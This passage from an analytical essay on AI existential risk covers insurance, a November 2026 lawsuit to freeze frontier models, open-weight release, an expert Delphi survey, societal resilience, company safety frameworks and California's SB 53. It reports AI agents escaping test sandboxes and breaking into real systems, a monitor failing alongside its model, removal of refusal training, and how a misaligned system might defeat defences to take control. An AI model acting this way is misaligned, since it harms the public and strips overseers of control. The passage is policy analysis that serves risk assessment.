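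He accepts that no private company can insure against human extinction, but argues that some measures against insurable catastrophes should also reduce existential risk, to the extent that the two have the same causes. For example, the software that Anthropic now uses to stop models from breaking out of tests could prevent a costly crime next year and might help to contain a far more dangerous model later.

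The overlap is only partial, though, and insurers have no financial reason to reduce risks outside it. With a $20 billion limit, an insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $20 billion or $10 trillion of damage. Lowering the chance of such an accident from 2 to 1 per cent saves the insurer $200 million on average. Halving a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction saves it nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim. If the two measures competed for the same engineers, the insurer would choose the first. An AI system that behaved well until it could overpower everyone would also give rise to few claims before then, so the insurer might charge its developer a lower premium.

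### A tax on risk, or a cap on it

Governments can charge for risks that no private insurer would accept. In a footnote, Trout suggests that the government could act as insurer of last resort and charge AI developers premiums according to the danger they create. Nobody would be left to collect on the policy after extinction, so the premium would in effect be a tax equal to the expected harm to others from the company's activity. The government could spend the revenue on safety. Because the company pays in advance, the tax deters it even though no court would survive to punish it.

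The tax would depend on somebody's estimate of the risk. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, so at $10 million a life the tax would be $80 billion a year. If the chance were one in a billion, the tax would be $80 million. A clean safety record could not show which estimate was right, and the company would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower one. A tax set too high could stop a company from developing useful medicines or push its work to a country without the tax.

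Copying all of the Price-Anderson Act, including its cap on liability, could leave an AI developer with less reason to be careful than it has now. If Congress capped the developer's liability at $16.3 billion, halving a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe would save it only about $80 million in expected damages, compared with $2.5 billion without the cap. The cap does less harm in the nuclear industry because inspectors there can recognise an unsafe reactor and close it.

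Any public guarantee also has to be justified to the taxpayers who would fund it. For nuclear power, governments could argue that the whole country needed the electricity. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether the same argument holds for AI, which less clearly benefits everyone. She also points out that an AI disaster could cross borders and exceed what any single state could pay for. An insurance scheme funded by American premiums might protect Americans reasonably well but leave victims in poorer countries with nobody to claim from.

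### Suing before the disaster

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the four advocacy groups want an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. A court can issue an injunction before any damage occurs, and it would work equally well against a company that could never pay for that damage.

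The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups call five practices unlawful, including building superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves. By the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

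Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, and a risk of extinction has not yet caused anyone such a loss. Advocacy groups can get around this because California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can count as a loss the staff time it diverts to fighting a harmful practice. Even then, they must persuade a judge that the harm is likely enough to justify an injunction that would cost the defendants enormous sums. Judges are usually reluctant to grant injunctions against harm that is merely possible.

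The groups have tried to solve this by starting with harm that has already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. It then alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall on the State of Georgia's vote counts. These incidents make the danger look less speculative, but they would most naturally support a narrower order, such as one requiring better isolation during tests. The companies have already adopted some such measures.

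To justify stopping all development, the groups need evidence of the larger danger, and much of their evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors about insurance. The companies can't easily dismiss these statements as scaremongering by outsiders. But Altman's remark is more than a decade old, Amodei's phrase covers outcomes well short of extinction, and neither man has shown how to calculate the probability.

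The groups could wait for stronger evidence, but that evidence might come from a catastrophe too large for any court to remedy. A court order won now would bind only the companies they had sued, so developers elsewhere could continue their work.

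## Closed and open-weight models, and what only the developer can do

It made sense for the advocacy groups to sue developers, rather than users or the companies that rent out computers, because a developer controls its model at more points than anyone else. That claim is the main support for the third step of the argument, that managing existential risk from AI depends largely on the companies that build the most capable models. The claim fits closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, much better than it fits open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

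### From training to withdrawal

A developer's first chance to make a model safer is during training, when it chooses the data and decides what behaviour to reward. Outsiders rarely know about these choices. Anthropic chose the version of Mythos 5 that had not been trained to give up on impossible tasks, and the public learned of that choice only after the model had broken into real systems.

The developer then tests the model and decides whether to release it. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Outside testers such as AISI may find problems that the company missed, but they need the company's permission to test an unreleased model and usually can't block its release.

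The developer also has to keep the weights from being stolen. A government can warn a company about spies, but the company runs the computers that hold the weights. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama model, which leaked online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request.

If the weights stay secure, the developer can decide who uses the model. Google announced on 30 September 2026 that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer can also give security experts access first so they can repair software before criminals get the same help.

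Requests to a closed model pass through computers that the developer controls or supervises. The developer can therefore screen them automatically, refuse the dangerous ones and ban the people who send them. A business that builds on the model sees only its own customers' requests, and the police usually see only the results of a crime. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can change it or switch it off for everyone at once.

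Governments could intervene at each of these stages, but mostly by telling the developer what to do. The thesis is therefore more convincing as a claim about who can carry out safety measures than about who should choose them.

### What ends when the weights are public

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, at first only through its own services. It published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. Moonshot had all the powers of a closed developer for those twelve days, and permanently gave up most of them when it published the weights.

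| Stage | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training aims and data | The developer decides | The developer's choices last until someone retrains the model |
| Testing before release | The developer tests, with any outsiders it admits | Anyone can test, but too late to stop the release |
| Security of the weights | The developer guards them | There is nothing left to guard |
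| Access | The developer chooses the users | Anyone with enough computing power can use the model |
| Monitoring | The developer can screen requests | The developer sees only requests to its own service |
| Withdrawal | The developer can change the model or switch it off | Nobody can recall the copies |

Moonshot made some use of the first of these powers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, while the rest of the new training raised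 it by about 57. A rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, so a hacker who found Kimi too weak could download that model instead.

Other safeguards are easier to remove. Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. AISI's testers did not need to undo it when another DeepSeek model occasionally refused a hacking task, because they could just ask again a few times.

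Government testers can warn about an open-weight model before its weights are published, as they did with Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test in July, after Moonshot had launched the model but before the planned publication of its weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the testers found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not block offensive work. Neither government could stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing the weights, and it did so.

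Publishing a model's weights also makes it harder to mitigate harms much smaller than extinction. After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI had a record of his conversations and could change ChatGPT for every user. If a teenager has similar conversations with a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer never sees them. Parents might still find the messages, but the developer could only improve its next model, and anyone could keep using the old one. This weakens two of the five conditions, that someone sees the harm and that people can use the lesson next time.

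Open weights have large benefits too. AISI points out that a hospital or a company can run an open-weight model without sending private data to anyone, and that the developer cannot suddenly change or discontinue it. Some safety research is possible only with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use phones with no signal to diagnose disease in cassava leaves.

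Moonshot also had a commercial reason to publish K3's weights. Three days after unveiling the model, it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing power (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines. The model has nearly 3 trillion learned numbers, which at one byte each would fill almost 3 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most users therefore have to rent computers, and a rental company could refuse a customer it suspected. This gives rental companies some of the control that Moonshot gave up, but only until smaller models catch up. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

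### A head start of a few months

Closed developers can still protect the public from a dangerous capability as long as no open-weight model has it. In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026), the best open-weight model was about three months behind on an index that combines several tests. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

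The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The measure also counts only closed models that the public could use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their actual lead could be longer.

Other estimates are a little higher. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in May 2026, and Mozilla put it at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task a model can complete. Open-weight models seem further behind at hacking, which matters more here than their average ability. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October.

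In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had measured. If open-weight models trailed them by four to seven months, they would match those advances between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict this. But anyone planning defences had to allow for it, and few large organisations can replace their old software in four months.

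Defenders can also lose their advantage when they publish a security fix, because the fix can reveal the flaw. In another finding in Epoch AI's collection, researchers gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but had not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. When a closed model finds a flaw, therefore, the fix protects users only if it reaches them before someone uses an open-weight model to turn it into an attack.

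A closed developer that restricts a dangerous capability only delays its spread by some months, unless every other developer that could reach the same level also keeps its weights private. So the risk depends on the least cautious of the capable developers as well as on the leader. The least cautious one may be in another country and under pressure from competitors.

### Developers who build on other people's models

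A downstream developer is anyone who modifies or builds on a model that another company trained. Many of them make AI useful to people the original developer knows little about, for example by adapting a model for use in a hospital. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) identifies two ways they can also increase risk. They can remove safeguards, for instance by retraining a model so that it no longer refuses to give advice about acquiring chemical weapons. They can also make a model more capable, perhaps for a good purpose, without realising that the new ability is dangerous.

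Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, and many know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their changes. The original developer knows the model but cannot predict everything others will do with it. Once the weights are public, the original and downstream developers may never be in contact to share the information they need from each other.

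Williams and colleagues compare three policies. Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, which would cover the people making the changes but could burden thousands of harmless projects. They could require the original developer to limit what others can change, which is easier to enforce but might make developers too restrictive. Or they could add no new regulation, publish voluntary guidance and clarify who is liable for damage. Liability is especially weak here because a downstream developer with a few thousand dollars couldn't pay the damages for almost any serious accident.

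They recommend voluntary guidance now and some duties for original developers when governments regulate them. They would regulate downstream developers directly only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This puts most of the burden on the original developer, as the thesis would suggest. But the most effective duty would be to restrict access to the weights, which a government that wanted the benefits of open models would be reluctant to require.

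### The Delphi study

Experts on AI risk mostly agree that developers have a special responsibility, but they give governments about as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

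The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to misalignment. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-wide damage to democracy or privacy.

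This threshold is far below both extinction and the 5 billion deaths that Shulman and Thornley use. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and the United States recovered. The figures therefore include many disasters that ordinary mitigation could deal with afterwards.

The experts considered two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments continued existing practices but added no new measures against AI risks. In the second, they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for five of the 24 risks.

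| Risk | Existing practices | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. The categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under existing practices.

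The experts also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable, typically scoring them 4 or 5, while developers of general-purpose models scored 3 or 4. On responsibility, those developers and the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them typically scored 4 or 5, and the public scored 2 or 3.

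Saeri and colleagues think this makes sense because the same model can help with a cyberattack, a disinformation campaign and a weapon, so one safeguard in the model can reduce several risks. A user or a downstream business often acts too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst outcomes. They also recognise that most of the people in danger can't reduce it themselves, and that competition discourages developers from acting.

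These ratings support the thesis only in part. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of who ought to act, who has the skills and resources to act, and who contributes to the harm. An expert who believed developers ought to pay for the damage could give them the same score as one who believed only developers could prevent it. The thesis is about the second belief, which the study did not measure separately. The high scores for governments also suggest that few of the experts would leave the matter to the companies.

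The experts expected some of the largest reductions from practical measures to be in the gravest risks, which is evidence against the second step of the argument, that the usual ways of reducing harm work badly on those risks. They thought sensible, affordable efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost half, though it would still be among the highest of the 24 risks. Even with these efforts, they put the chance of catastrophe from every risk at 5 per cent or more.

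Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into the size of the reductions. A risk that starts at 21.5 per cent has more room to fall than one that starts at 10 per cent, so the largest reductions might result from the highest starting points. Measuring each reduction as a share of its starting figure partly corrects for this. By that measure, dangerous capabilities fall by 44 per cent and concentration of power by 39 per cent, a smaller difference than in the raw figures.

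The second scenario was also vague. The experts read only a short description of "practical" measures, so one might have imagined a few safety tests and another an international treaty. The survey had no question about which measures would work. Many of the experts may therefore have been thinking of measures that only developers can take, in which case the reductions would support the third step of the argument but undermine the second.

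The probabilities may be too high. People who study a risk tend to worry about it more than others do, and experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments whose estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Those tournaments counted only disasters that killed hundreds of millions of people, so both sets of figures could be right. If they are, humanity would survive most of the catastrophes that the experts feared.

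The table also shows a tradeoff that the thesis tends to obscure. Keeping the most capable models closed makes dangerous capabilities easier to control, but it concentrates power in a few companies, which the experts considered almost as grave. Publishing the weights spreads that power but gives up the control over dangerous capabilities.

### Protection outside the companies

If capable models will spread no matter what the leading developers do, it may be better to prepare society for them. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between changing what AI can do or who can get it, which is mostly up to developers, and adapting society so that a given capability does less harm. They compare this to climate policy, where countries try both to reduce emissions and to protect themselves against floods.

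They expect the first approach to become less effective as computing gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered to train a model of the same quality for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A rule for every model above that level would soon apply to small companies and eventually to individuals. A rule for only the most capable models at any given time could remain practical for longer, but it would not cover older models that are still dangerous.

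Restrictions also affect legitimate users. A model that knows nothing about viruses is less useful to terrorists, but also to medical students and vaccine researchers. If society were better protected against a biological attack, developers could safely leave more of that knowledge in their models.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds of measure: avoiding the dangerous use, defending against it when it happens, and remedying the damage. For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, countries could agree to find and prosecute those responsible, which would deter some attackers. The grid's operators could use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. If an attack succeeded, hospitals would need backup power and engineers would need to have practised restarting the grid. None of these measures requires help from the company whose model the attackers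 used.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep spotting new dangers, choosing responses and checking whether those work. This is ordinary mitigation with more foresight, and it has often worked slowly. Governments took decades to act on smoking, one of their examples, after the harm was well understood. Bernardi and colleagues admit that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage could be irreversible.

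Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a more recent case for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, but argue that people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems safe is only one, and they consider resilience the most neglected of the others. They also criticise the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming that a superintelligent system would overcome every obstacle.

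This shows that people outside a few companies can do something, but society is not necessarily becoming more resilient. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is quickly becoming essential to American critical infrastructure, such as power and water, and that people are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. If operators can no longer run a power station without AI, they have one fewer way to recover when the AI fails.

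### Which existential catastrophes resilience could stop

Resilience is most promising against misuse, including an engineered pandemic. Even with perfect instructions from an AI model, a terrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, health agencies can watch for unusual infections, and governments can store protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. These measures work whether the terrorist used a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. They might also keep enough people alive to rebuild if the attack could not be contained.

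Suppose an attack has to get past three such defences, and each fails independently one time in ten. One attack in 1,000 would then cause a global disaster. If open-weight models led to 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If developers kept attempts down to ten, it would be about 1 per cent. Strong defences make each attempt less likely to succeed, and control over models reduces the number of attempts, so each makes the other more effective.

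Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, and this gap lets the two approaches help each other. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing new models in stages and using the best ones for defence before equally capable models spread. Only the developer can provide this head start, but other people have to use it. A few months may be long enough to repair a web browser, but it is far too short to build vaccine factories, so society has to start on the slower measures before any model makes them urgent.

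Resilience would be much less reliable against a misaligned AI system that was trying to take control. Defences against terrorists are fairly independent, because someone who fools a DNA company gains no advantage over a vaccine laboratory. A highly capable system could study all the defences together and wait until it had found a way past every one. Three defences that each fail one time in ten could then all fail together almost one time in ten. Remedies would be useless if the system had already taken away people's power to respond, which is the third condition for ordinary mitigation.

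Kapoor and colleagues could reply that such a system would also face obstacles, because it would need computers, electricity, money and probably human help, and people can make all of these harder to get. Banks can check who is moving money, laboratories can insist on meeting their customers, and armies can keep AI away from their weapons. These are what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance measures, and they could delay a takeover long enough for someone to notice it.

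How much resilience measures would help depends on what is slowing AI down now. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because doctors have to trust it, regulators have to approve it and managers have to reorganise the work. A system acting without permission would not need to wait for any of them. It would still face physical limits, such as the time it takes to build a factory, but it could get around some of these by breaking into existing machines, as several models did by accident in 2026. People who expect physical and human obstacles to stop a much more intelligent opponent have good reason to put resilience first. Those who do not will want to prevent anyone from building such a system, which resilience cannot do.

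Many of the defences would also use AI to find software flaws, screen suspicious orders or monitor other AI systems. If these systems had the same faults as the attacker, they could fail at the same moment, as Anthropic's monitoring model did with Mythos 5. A society that relied on such monitors would still depend on the companies that trained them.

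## Company safety frameworks and California's SB 53

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The frameworks began as promises that a company could change whenever it liked. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and other governments have passed similar rules.

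### Threshold, test and safeguard

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy names capabilities that would make a model dangerous. Anthropic tests its models for these capabilities, and if a model crosses a threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards for that model.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that might do catastrophic damage. Testers can't have someone make and use such a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as asking the model to solve problems that come up in laboratory work. They then have to judge how much a model that scores well would help a real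 attacker.

Above this threshold, Anthropic applies safeguards that it calls ASL-3. Automatic filters check requests and answers, though trusted users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to find "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and protects the model weights from theft. The policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 plan for another safeguard, in which a model that needs little compute scans conversations afterwards and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model.

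In the first version, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI.

### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and listed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing, which is a fair reason, although the change also relaxed the deadline it had missed.

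Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) kept the policy's central public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But it narrowed one of those measures by no longer requiring ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic explained that the weapons danger came mainly from many users getting around the filters, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. Eight days after relaxing the standard, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

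Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

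The old promise had also become hard to apply, and a promise to stop at a threshold gives little protection if the company can't tell when it has reached it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

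Anthropic has replaced the promise with a list of safety goals, on which it publicly grades itself, and a Risk Report published every three to six months. The report must cover the danger that remains after all safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. In some cases, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. The public therefore learns more about Anthropic's models than it did under the old policy, but has less assurance about what the company will do if one of them is too dangerous.

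### If a rival goes ahead

The collective action argument needs more support than it first seems to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless developer's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer's model has an independent 1 per cent chance. If the careful developer pauses, the total risk is 10 per cent. If it carries on and nothing else changes, the total rises to 1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 10.9 per cent. Carrying on makes the world safer only if it cuts the careless developer's risk below about 9 per cent.

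Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that it can do this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, which could increase the risk from the careless developer. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

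Anthropic retains some conditional commitments. If it has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will match their precautions or wait until it can. Anthropic has no duty to delay in the situation that worries people most, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. If it relies heavily on the argument that others are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

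OpenAI made a similar allowance in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is less specific. It presents some measures as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless all the relevant companies adopted them.

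OpenAI's version has the clearest limits because it requires the company to stay safer than its worst rival, rather than match it. But if that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could still weaken its own a great deal. All three companies also need to know what their competitors are doing with unreleased models, which competitors keep secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditional promises apply.

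A company can still stop without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off releasing new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could last beyond January, and that Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a model while it improved its monitoring. The delay cost Anthropic money and is some evidence against the view that Version 3 was only an excuse to keep going. But six weeks is about as long a delay as a leading company can sustain, and nobody knows what Anthropic would do if the safeguards needed two years.

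### A threshold that Anthropic expects to pass

The threshold for automated AI research bears most directly on existential risk, because AI systems that greatly speed up AI development could bring about all the other dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

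Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. The evaluator METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. At that rate, the improvement in the example above would be about 76 times instead of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by that date. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations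 leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the prospectus with earlier drafts. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. In October it had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened to it before. Two days after the November filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

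Under the 2023 policy, a company in this position would have had to put adequate safeguards in place or stop. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to examine its models' aims more systematically and to invest in ambitious security research. These measures are useful, but Anthropic decides whether they are enough, and it has not published the forecasts that led to its decision.

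### What SB 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. The year before, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban and relies mainly on disclosure.

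The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature's findings state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The words "in part" make this weaker than the claim that managing the risk depends largely on these companies. They also fit the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts considered governments about as responsible as developers. The legislature also expected that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous later and need a further law.

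SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

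A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, review it every year and follow it. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and any role outside evaluators played. It can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Companies can do great damage with a model before they release it, so the law also covers models that only their own staff use. According to the legislature's summary, which CalMatters reproduces, large developers must send assessments of these internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

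Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it kills or injures someone, so if a foreign government stole a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until it led to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

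The narrower definition leaves out many near misses, which is a serious weakness in a law about catastrophes. Anthropic probably had no duty under this law to report the four break-ins it disclosed in 2026, because they injured nobody and the company found no attempt at concealment.

The law gives some protection to employees who tell regulators or their employer about a violation, or about a danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, less than one day's revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

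SB 53 makes a company's safety framework binding, but the company chooses what to put in it. Anthropic meets the legal duty with a separate compliance document and wrote its most ambitious plans into its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

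New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

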